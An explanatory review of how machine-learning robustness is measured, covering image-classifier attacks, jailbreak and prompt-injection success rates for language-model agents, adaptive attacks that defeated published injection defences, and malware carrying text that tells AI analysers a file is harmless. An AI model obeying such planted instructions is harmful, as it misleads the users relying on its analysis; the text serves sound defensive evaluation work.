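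Hidden gradients can produce what Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", in which a defence appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one. Suppose a developer reports 80% robust accuracy against white-box attacks and 60% against black-box attacks. A white-box attacker could ignore the parameters and run the black-box attack, so the true white-box figure cannot be above 60%, and the white-box test must have missed errors. The same applies if a model seems to withstand untargeted attacks better than targeted ones, because any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

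Athalye and colleagues list other signs that a test is flawed: one large step works better than many small ones, random changes cause errors that a gradient attack missed, or an attacker who can change the image without limit still sometimes fails. Passing these checks does not prove that a model is robust.

Carlini and colleagues give another reason to keep the standard definition. They concede that norm balls don't match real threats well, but think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. The road sign tests suggest this is less certain for particular attacks on a complete product. It is more plausible for attackers who have time to adapt to the system, since adaptive attacks broke the 18 defences.

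### What would justify assuming a weaker attacker?

A developer who wants to assume a weaker attacker needs evidence for each power they take away:

- **Knowledge:** the developer should give a tester the training data and method, let them build the best substitute they can, and measure how well their attacks transfer. It isn't enough that the parameters are secret.
- **Computing power:** the claim should rest on a precise hardness assumption. The fact that today's attacks fail is not enough, since this was also true of the defences that hid their gradients.
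- **Queries:** the developer should measure what a new account costs and how many flagged queries it can make before the system suspends it. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers report total and flagged queries separately, so that a reader can apply the prices of their own system.
- **Timing and control:** the tester should attack the complete system under real conditions, with methods designed for it.

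It also helps to report results against both the strong attacker and the weaker one. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues was 18 percentage points more accurate under black-box attack than under white-box attack. That advantage depends on attackers never obtaining the network's parameters or building a better substitute model.

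## How are language models measured against persistent attackers?

Testers study both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user.

The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Injections matter most for agents, which can send emails, run commands or spend money. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's testing, Anthropic notes that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. The attacker can therefore replay the attack against many agents after posting it only once.

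### What does the attack success rate average?

Testers usually start with a fixed list of goals, such as harmful requests or actions an agent should never take. They try up to $k$ prompts for each goal and report the share of goals reached at least once:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{j\le k}\; s(g_i,p_{ij})$$

Here $g_i$ is one of the $n$ goals, $p_{ij}$ is the $j$th prompt tried for it, and $s$ is 1 if the prompt works and 0 if it fails. This measure has the same structure as the expected worst-case risk, except that goals replace the starting points and a search over prompts replaces the search over small changes. The tester still picks the goals, and each one counts once.

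Tests of language models have no counterpart to the norm ball, which keeps an altered picture close enough to the original to share its label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026) that there are some answers a model should never give, whatever the prompt, so testers have no reason to keep the prompt close to an original. Testers nearly always let the attacker write any prompt.

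Instead, the most important limit on the attacker is the number of attempts, $k$. An injection test also limits where the attacker can write, for example to the body of one email.

Testers also need a substitute for the correct label. In an injection test, a program can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action. For jailbreaks, another language model usually judges whether the answer is harmful, which is much less certain. Rando and colleagues point out that even what counts as success is unsettled. For example, an attacker gains nothing if the model merely repeats harmful text that the attacker supplied.

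### How do success rates grow with more attempts?

Some developers publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. The last column below shows what the rate would be if every attempt were independent and as likely to succeed as the first.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction from one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older injection benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
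| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer injection benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the second from VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The other rows are from the Opus 5 card.

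The Opus 4.6 figures are for the model without extra safeguards. With safeguards, attackers' success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. Anthropic's later test of this kind has 14 scenarios. If the February test did too, attackers succeeded in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, so a single figure for "prompt injection" would hide the difference between environments.

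The newer benchmark grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The security company Gray Swan built it with the UK and US government AI testing institutes and several developers, including Anthropic. It has 28 scenarios in which an attacker uses an injection to try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or deleting files. The organisers selected 1,130 of the participants' attacks, each of which worked against several models.

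Comparisons between developers need some care because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include some. This would tend to favour the other companies' models. Anthropic also warns that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable, because participants had targeted that model when creating the attacks.

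### Why is the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol lower than predicted?

If every attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be $1-0.969^{15}$, or about 38%. The measured rate was lower, at 20.0%, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

For example, the two measured rates would result if each attempt had a 14% chance of success in about 22% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The attacker could then never succeed in more than about 22% of scenarios, however many times they tried.

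But the success rates for 1 and 15 attempts also fit a beta distribution, the family of curves that the prediction method SABER uses. Under that assumption, the success rate would reach about 43% after 200 attempts and 55% after 1,000. We therefore can't tell from these two rates whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed in most scenarios. Nor can we tell from the benchmark, because it has only about 40 attacks per scenario.

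The ranking of models also depends on the test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the three versions of GPT-5.6, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of injections hidden in material that the model processes. These succeeded on 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. When OpenAI's automated attacker instead played a user trying to override the model's instructions, it succeeded against Sol on only about 0.05% of attempts.

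### Should testers count attempts or scenarios?

A benchmark of fixed attacks shows little about an attacker who adapts, so Anthropic also reports tests in which the attackers refine their methods. It counts the results in two ways: the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These are the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before acting, and without additional safeguards:

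| Test | Opus 4.8, attempts | Opus 4.8, scenarios | Opus 5, attempts | Opus 5, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

The two counts can show very different amounts of improvement between models. In coding, attempts succeeded about a thirteenth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, but the number of vulnerable scenarios fell by less than half. A persistent attacker with one of those 13 goals would have succeeded at least once in 200 attempts.

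Averaging over attempts can also hide a single weak point. In the graphical interface test, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario. The attacker succeeded in 7.5% of the 200 attempts at that scenario and in none of the 200 attempts at each of the other 13. An attacker who can choose the scenario therefore has a much higher chance of success than the 0.54% average.

Safeguards reduced most of these rates further. In coding, tools that inspect incoming material for injected instructions reduced attacks' success against Opus 5 to 0.18% of attempts, with successes in 4 of 40 scenarios. In the browser, Anthropic combined such tools with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

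Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. And an attacker would look for the vulnerable ones instead of sampling at random.

Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every failure. But in the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker learned its methods on earlier models before using them on Opus 5, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

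### How do defences fare against adaptive attackers?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested them only against fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs not tailored to the defence.

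Nasr and colleagues instead tested each defence against an attacker suited to it, with a large computing budget. The attackers, some of them programs and others people, repeatedly tried a prompt and used the result to improve it. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the successful attacks had not simply fooled the scoring system.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
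|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON, Data Sentinel | 76% to 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

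Nasr and colleagues also ran the fixed test on some of these defences. Attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate, compared with 96% for the adaptive attack.

Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its full design. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but not enough for a defender to rely on it.

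People were the strongest attackers. More than 500 entered an online competition, and collectively they succeeded every time on a selected set of scenarios and defences. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the fixed attacks never did. The comparison favours the people, because only one of them had to succeed in each case. Still, the result is the opposite of that for image classifiers, where simple programs find errors far better than any person can. A developer who runs only automated tests on a language model may miss attacks that a patient person would find.

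These results show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort a typical attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately, arguing that a defence lacks the kind of security that cryptography provides if a cluster of ordinary chips can overcome it in a day. They still see some value in filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

In the study, a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks was almost no evidence that a defence would withstand an attacker who adapted to it. The study doesn't show that current models would fail as often as those tested.

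### Does further refinement always help?

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that most of an attacker's gains can come early. The study used automated attackers to test three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

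An adaptive search succeeded on 5.02% of requests against Claude Fable 5. Fixed transformations of the text, which did not use the model's answers, succeeded on only 0.04% of about 47,000 attempts. Adapting to the model therefore helped a great deal, though further steps of adaptation helped less. Franco counted 477 successes against Fable 5, of which 247 came at the first step. He concludes that additional computation brings an attacker diminishing returns.

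This is weaker evidence against the value of persistence than it may seem. The search stopped after three steps, and the later steps still produced 230 successes, nearly doubling the total. Returns would also diminish in any test where some requests are easier than others. The study can't show what an attacker would achieve with 200 attempts, the number at which the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 became so high.

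Success rates again vary widely around the average, depending on the request. In the two types of attack that Franco ran on all three models, 8.19% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded overall, but 45.6% succeeded for requests about psychological manipulation.

Franco's results also show how much the score depends on choices other than the attack:

- **The judges:** across the same two types of attack, the success rate against Fable 5 was 2.72%. It would have been 4.45% if one judge's vote had been enough, and 0.82% if all five had had to agree.
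- **Refusals:** Fable 5 returned an empty response to almost half of the prompts. Counting only the prompts it answered, the adaptive search succeeded 9.74% of the time, close to the 10.13% for Opus 4.8. An empty response prevents harm, much as abstention does, but the score doesn't show how often the model also fails to answer honest users.
- **The attacker:** Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, at 8.19% compared with 2.72%. However, Franco used a newer attacking model against it, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

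Franco tested the models without the filters and monitoring that a finished product may have. For its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead tested prompt injections with a classifier that can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, as happens in its products. Users learn more from such a test about the product they have, but less about the model itself. Results also go out of date quickly. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

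### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks against language models is not making progress, and that another decade of work may not change this. They think the problems have become harder because researchers can't define harm or the attacker's limits precisely, have no reliable method for finding the worst prompt, and struggle to compare results since companies change their models without notice. Even the well-defined problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after ten years.

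The measured gains seriously challenge this view. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, attack success rates fell in every setting Anthropic tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described the browser result as a possible turning point, but also cited OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack. But they argue that developers may have improved robustness on average while having "barely improved" it in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack.

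The Opus 5 results support part of this argument. The full worst case, in which one success anywhere is enough, was still 100% in the coding and graphical interface tests, with or without safeguards. But more than the average improved. The number of vulnerable scenarios fell from 7 to 1 in the graphical interface test and from 81 to 11 in the browser. In the coding test, the attacker needed about 14 attempts per success against Opus 4.8 and about 180 against Opus 5. The extra attempts are a real obstacle for an attacker who risks detection each time.

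The claim of no progress therefore seems too strong for prompt injections, where a program can often check whether an attack worked. It is more plausible for jailbreaks, where the score depends on the judge and Fable 5.1 may be less robust than Fable 5.

Rando and colleagues are more convincing about evaluation. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had reached nearly perfect scores, so no single test can compare several years of models. Some of the adaptive attackers Anthropic uses also change over time. The attack success rate may fall because the model is stronger, the attacker is weaker or the scenarios are easier, and outsiders often can't tell which.

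One response is to study simpler problems. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that current benchmarks confuse what a model's developers want it to refuse with whether an attacker can change its behaviour. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, so a model whose developers never trained it to avoid this would fail without any attack. Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring each kind of harm separately, using models that anyone can download, and comparing defences on shared leaderboards.

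A failed attack is weak evidence that a language model is secure. When an attack on an image classifier fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, that suggests the test is flawed. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when the model has no defence and the attacker has no limits, so testers can no longer rely on this check, which was one of their simplest.

Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined problems for basic research. A tester could, for instance, let the attacker add only a fixed number of words to a request. This limit would work somewhat like the norm ball and make defences easier to compare, but it would be open to the same objection, that a real attacker has no reason to respect it. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state whether they are studying a real threat or a simplified problem, and that others judge the work accordingly.

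A less drastic change would be to fix the number of attempts before testing begins, so that developers can't choose the most flattering number afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol's result, for example, is 3.1% with 1 attempt and 20.0% with 15. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which reviews 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety, recommends setting the number in advance and testing fixed versions of each model so that others can repeat the work.

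## Which real attacks fit the standard definition, and when is robustness worth its cost?

In 2019, the computer security researcher Florian Tramèr posed four questions for deciding whether the standard definition of robustness describes a real attack:

1. Is there an adversary?
2. Does the attacker's average success matter?
3. What access does the attacker have to the model?
4. Must the altered input keep its meaning?

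The standard definition fits best when an attacker gains from the model's errors, cares how many inputs get through, knows the model well, and must keep each input recognisable. The table applies the questions to three systems.

| Question | Stop signs and self-driving cars | Malware detection | Ad-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an adversary? | Perhaps a vandal, with little to gain | Yes, with money at stake | Yes, websites lose income when visitors block ads |
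| Does average success matter? | Not if the attacker can choose the sign | No, one undetected program may be enough | Mostly, since a website wants as many ads as possible to appear |
| What access is there? | Usually none to the car's software | Often a copy of the detector | A copy, if anyone can install the blocker |
| Must meaning be preserved? | No, the attacker can cover the sign | The program must still work, but can look completely different | Yes, visitors must still see the ad |

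Evading an ad-blocker fits the standard definition best, at least when the blocker recognises ads by their appearance. If a website earns money for each ad that visitors see, getting 90% of its ads past the blocker is worth twice as much as getting 45% past it. Advertisers supply the ads, so the website can't switch to an easier one. The fit is still imperfect, because the website could add a visible border if the advertiser agreed, and it can show one successful ad to millions of people.

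Malware authors have much more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that a malware author would start from a randomly drawn malicious program and change it only slightly. Many already encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it. An imperfect detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change.

### Would an attacker bother with a subtle change?

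Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker would have to make undetectable changes. They also examined the scenarios that other researchers had used to justify the standard definition. For each one, they considered whether the rules matched the threat and whether an attacker would prefer a method unrelated to machine learning.

Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so the car's designers have to handle missing and misleading signs anyway. A classifier that resists tiny changes to an image but misses ordinary signs more often isn't clearly an improvement.

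Other scenarios have similar problems:

- **Number plates:** a driver might subtly alter a plate so that a traffic camera misreads it but the police notice nothing. But a person may review the photograph, and anyone wrongly fined can go to court. A retractable cover or some fake mud would defeat the human reviewer too.
- **Cheques:** a forger might make a machine read a larger amount than the one written. A bank teller who compares the picture with the transaction would notice the mismatch, so a traditional forgery may work better.
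- **Face recognition:** an intruder might impersonate an authorised person at a guarded checkpoint. A good prosthetic mask could fool both the guard and the camera, while patterned glasses fool only the camera.

These arguments are based on what a sensible attacker would do rather than on records of actual crimes. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and an attacker in a setting they did not consider might still need an invisible change. But a researcher who claims a security benefit should be the one to describe that setting.

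### What do attackers actually do?

Evidence from deployed systems also suggests that attackers favour simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined fake login pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector. The detector compares features such as logos and page layouts, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it sent them 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

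Most of the tricks needed no mathematics. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On some pages they left out the logo or the name. These changes are often easy to see, but a hurried visitor may still type in a password.

The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it could miss successful gradient attacks, which might have led the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that it is very hard to tell from a finished page how an attacker made it. The study therefore can't rule out sophisticated attacks, although it does show that simple tricks are common.

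An attacker may also have to get past more than a single model. Facebook's spam defence first looks for automated activity, then checks whether the account is genuine, looks for unusual behaviour, and finally classifies the content. If each of these four layers independently stopped half of all attempts, about 6% would get through. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer stopped them, so they learn less from each failure than they would when testing a single classifier.

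Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a contest in which participants had to alter ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely:

| Final rank | Queries | Time to final submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 days, two people |
| Second | 343 | Not reported here |
| Third | 608 | 12 days, one person |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Not reported here |

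The first team used the fewest queries but took far longer than the third. The first team's 42 days overstate its work, because its members deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. The fourth team used automation and probably needed little human effort. A limit of a few hundred queries would have stopped the fourth team but not a patient expert.

Attackers also have to vary their inputs, because otherwise a defender who catches one can recognise the rest. In a discussion reported by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than computing an adversarial example.

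Some attackers still reuse a trick. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes malware containing text meant to mislead language models that analyse suspicious files. Fetterman's security research group, Cisco Talos, collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. In the earliest family, a comment tells AI systems that the file is harmless and only generates prime numbers, although the file contains no code that does this. The same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four separate actors.

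The best of these techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. They are easy to add, but the model has to be able to read the text, so a defender can search for it. Fetterman recommends building analysis tools that treat text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction. These attacks are clearly adversarial examples in the broad sense, and they come from real attackers. But the standard definition doesn't describe attackers who choose the program, add whatever text they like and copy what others have used, as these did.

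### How much access do attackers have?

Few companies give outsiders the access that a white-box attacker needs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it. 34.6% reported that outsiders had the access needed for black-box attacks, which don't require the model's parameters.

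The number of queries that respondents allowed outsiders also varied widely. About 37% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the black-box attacks in the comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues see this as a mismatch between research and practice. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more, and about 24% of respondents allowed more.

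These figures describe access, not successful attacks. An attacker may also steal a company's model in a break-in, and one who can only send queries may still build a good substitute. About a fifth of respondents did not answer the question about queries.

In an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues found that 17.3% had seen someone circumvent one of their AI systems. Only three practitioners described an attack with adversarial examples. Two of them reported vision errors in autonomous vehicles, but both doubted that anyone had caused the errors intentionally. The third described people who used spam to improve their results in a job search.

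Many respondents gave no useful details, and a company can't report an attack it never noticed. Still, the reasons respondents gave for considering such attacks irrelevant match Tramèr's questions fairly closely. Eleven thought attackers could not reach the model's inputs, ten said the threat did not apply to their use of AI, and seven doubted that anyone would be motivated to try.

### When does a robust model pay for itself?

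A company that might face attacks still has to decide whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris treat this as a comparison of costs in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*.

Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$ and a robust model has accuracy $A-z$, so $z$ is the accuracy the company gives up. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An error on an ordinary input costs $c_n$, and an error on an attack costs $c_a$. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as it errs on other inputs. The average costs per input are then

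$$\text{ordinary model: } c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p$$

$$\text{robust model: } \big[c_n(1-p)+c_a p\big](1-A+z)$$

The robust model is cheaper if

$$z < \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z < Ap$. The robust model prevents errors on a share $Ap$ of inputs, the attacks that the ordinary model would have classified correctly without the attacker's changes, but it makes extra errors on a share $z$ of all inputs.

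In the example from Raff and colleagues, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The company can give up at most 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The result changes a great deal if a successful attack costs more or less than an ordinary error:

| Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary error | Largest worthwhile loss of accuracy | Lowest acceptable accuracy |
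|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.10 points | 94.90% |
| The same | 0.95 points | 94.05% |
| 10 times | 8.7 points | 86.3% |
| 100 times | 47.7 points | 47.3% |

An error caused by an attacker can realistically cost more than an ordinary one. If a lender mistakenly approves a bad loan to an ordinary borrower, the borrower may repay some of it or a court may recover the money. If the borrower is a fraudster, the money may already be in a country that won't cooperate. A company that assumes both errors cost the same could therefore reject a robust model that would have saved it money.

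Robust models also cost more to train. With equal error costs $c$ and an extra training cost of $D$ per prediction, the robust model pays only if

$$c > \frac{D}{Ap-z}$$

and $z$ is less than $Ap$. Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million and the model makes 10 million predictions before its replacement, so $D$ is 10 cents. If the robust model gives up half a percentage point of accuracy in the example above, each error has to cost more than about $22 for it to be worthwhile.

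Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The usual robust training procedure on CIFAR-10 takes nine times as much computation per round, though larger models and extra data add to the total.

### How do real models compare?

The simple rule assumes that a robust model stops attacks almost completely, which no current image classifier does. A more general version uses measured accuracies. Let $\Delta C$ be the accuracy that the robust model loses on unaltered inputs, and $\Delta R$ the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. With equal costs, it makes fewer errors overall if

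$$p > \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C+\Delta R}$$

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard is 1.10 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the undefended network listed there and 73.71 points more accurate under attack. It is the better choice if attacks make up more than about 1.5% of inputs. The adversarially trained network in the comparison by Robey and colleagues lost 10 points on unaltered images and gained about 46 under attack, so it is the better choice only if attacks make up more than about 18% of inputs.

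The choice between these two models and their undefended counterparts therefore depends heavily on how much the defence lowers ordinary accuracy, and also on whether the measured gain under attack is real.

### What happened to the 7.1% threshold?

An early calculation of this kind concerned adversarial logit pairing, a defence that *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) applied to ImageNet. Logits are the scores that a network computes for each label before converting them to probabilities. The method adds a penalty during adversarial training when the logits for an image and its attacked version differ. This encourages the network to give both versions similar scores for every label, as well as the same final label.

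Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attacks with changes of up to 16/255, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. They used targeted attacks, which they considered more meaningful on ImageNet because many of its labels, such as those for dog breeds, are very similar.

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow calculated that a developer should prefer this defence to an undefended model if attacks made up at least about 7.1% of inputs. Given the two models' accuracies under attack, that threshold implies that the defence loses about 2.1 points of accuracy on unaltered images. A third model, trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, was not the best choice at any share of attacks. The method can therefore rule out some models even when nobody knows $p$.

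The next month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) showed in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that the threshold did not hold when they attacked the published version of the model. Kannan and colleagues had used attacks of at most 10 steps. Engstrom and colleagues ran theirs for up to 1,000, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The attack made the model return the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time.

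At that accuracy, the defence gains almost nothing under attack, so it can't make up for the accuracy it loses on ordinary images, however common attacks are. The defence's developers accepted the result when Engstrom and colleagues contacted them, but said that their original figures came from different, unreleased models. The attack therefore refutes the claim only for the released models.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, were slightly more favourable. They found that adversarial logit pairing may provide some robustness, especially alongside adversarial training, but much less than its developers had claimed. Two cheaper versions only made adversarial examples harder to find. The threshold is very sensitive to the size of the true gain:

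| Gain in accuracy under attack | Share of attacks needed to justify the defence |
|---|---|
| 27.2 points, as first reported | 7.1% |
| 5 points | 29% |
| 1 point | 68% |
| None | No share is enough |

The last three gains are hypothetical and assume the same loss of 2.1 points on unaltered images. The undefended model's accuracy under attack was already close to zero, so a better attack could only raise the threshold. A developer should therefore treat a figure like 7.1% as a minimum, and be cautious about a defence that would stop being worthwhile if its robust accuracy were somewhat lower.

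### Is the share of attacks fixed?

These calculations treat $p$ as fixed by the environment, like the share of photographs taken at night. Goodfellow acknowledges that $p$ may depend on the model, because attackers may target vulnerable models more often.

This can make robustness more valuable than it appears. Suppose 5% of an undefended model's inputs would be attacks, but only 0.2% of a robust model's inputs are, because robustness deters attackers. If the company measures 0.2% on its robust model and applies the rule $z<Ap$ with $A=95\%$, it will conclude that robustness is worth at most 0.19 points of accuracy. Under the assumptions Raff and colleagues make, however, $p$ should be the share of attacks the undefended model would face, since deterring attacks is part of the benefit of robustness. The correct limit is therefore 4.75 points.

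But the rule can overstate the value of robustness. It assumes that attackers cannot choose inputs the robust model gets wrong. An attacker who finds an ordinary error and resubmits that input will succeed nearly every time against either model. The robust model then has no advantage on attacked inputs and makes more errors on other inputs, so it is the worse choice for any $z$ above zero.

Attackers' share of inputs, $p$, is also a poor measure of the harm they intend. On a service that handles a million images a day, one person with a simple program could send 10,000 and bring $p$ to about 1%. Most of those might be harmless experiments, and a single successful payment fraud could cost more than all of them. A company with a few determined attackers may learn more by estimating the total damage each could do than by multiplying $p$ by an average cost.

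Raff and colleagues suggest estimating $p$ by carefully checking a random sample of predictions. If 300 random inputs contain no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that $p$ is below 1%. This works only if the people checking can recognise an attack, and it provides little information about a rare attack that could cost the company a lot of money.

### When is another protection cheaper?

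A company can often reduce its losses without a robust model. Raff and colleagues recommend measures such as asking customers to register with a credit card, adding hand-written rules, and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. These measures have drawbacks too, including extra work for honest users, but they don't necessarily lower the model's accuracy.

One of their examples is a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. The criminals posed as other people using stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos), and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have protected the system better. A classifier that withstood small pixel changes would not have addressed the use of stolen identities.

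The case for robust methods is stronger for Cylance, a malware detector. Researchers studied the product and found text that it associated with harmless programs. When they added this text to malicious files, the detector accepted the files. Home users could buy the product, so access was hard to restrict. Lowd and Meek had studied a similar attack years earlier, in which spammers add innocent words to their messages to get past filters. A defence against these attacks would need to be robust to added text of any length, which a small norm ball does not represent.

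Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models immediately, with exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products. They consider white-box attacks with adversarial examples impractical in most settings, because an attacker who has broken in far enough to steal a model can usually do damage more directly. The Cylance case shows why this reasoning doesn't apply to products that customers can buy and study.

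Their judgement rests partly on how few attacks have been recorded, which could change. As companies fix easier weaknesses, fooling the model may become attackers' easiest option. Raff and colleagues therefore still recommend including robustness in long-term plans.

### Why keep the standard definition?

Many researchers who developed or used the standard definition never intended it to model real attackers. Kannan and colleagues describe norm limits as a simplified task that is easier to benchmark, and say their defence is not enough to secure a real system. The norm-ball problem is easy to score but has remained hard to solve, and Goodfellow calls it the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient.

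Researchers hoped that solutions to the simple problem would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this had not happened by 2018. The best methods trained networks directly on the benchmark's own attack and did not seem to protect against others. That weakens the security argument for the benchmark, but researchers can still use the problem to study how networks learn.

Raff and colleagues make a similar point after arguing against most practical uses of robust models. They think it is scientifically important to understand why a change that seems harmless to a person can completely alter a model's output. An explanation could reveal what the model has learned and whether people should trust it. Szegedy and colleagues did not have a security motive for their original 2013 study either.

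Robustness also has practical uses that involve no attacker. In model-based optimisation, for example, an engineer trains a model to predict how well a design will work and then searches for the design with the highest predicted score. The search may find a bad design that the model rates as excellent, so it exploits errors much as an attacker would. Robustness to small changes could help near known designs, but the search may also move far from them.

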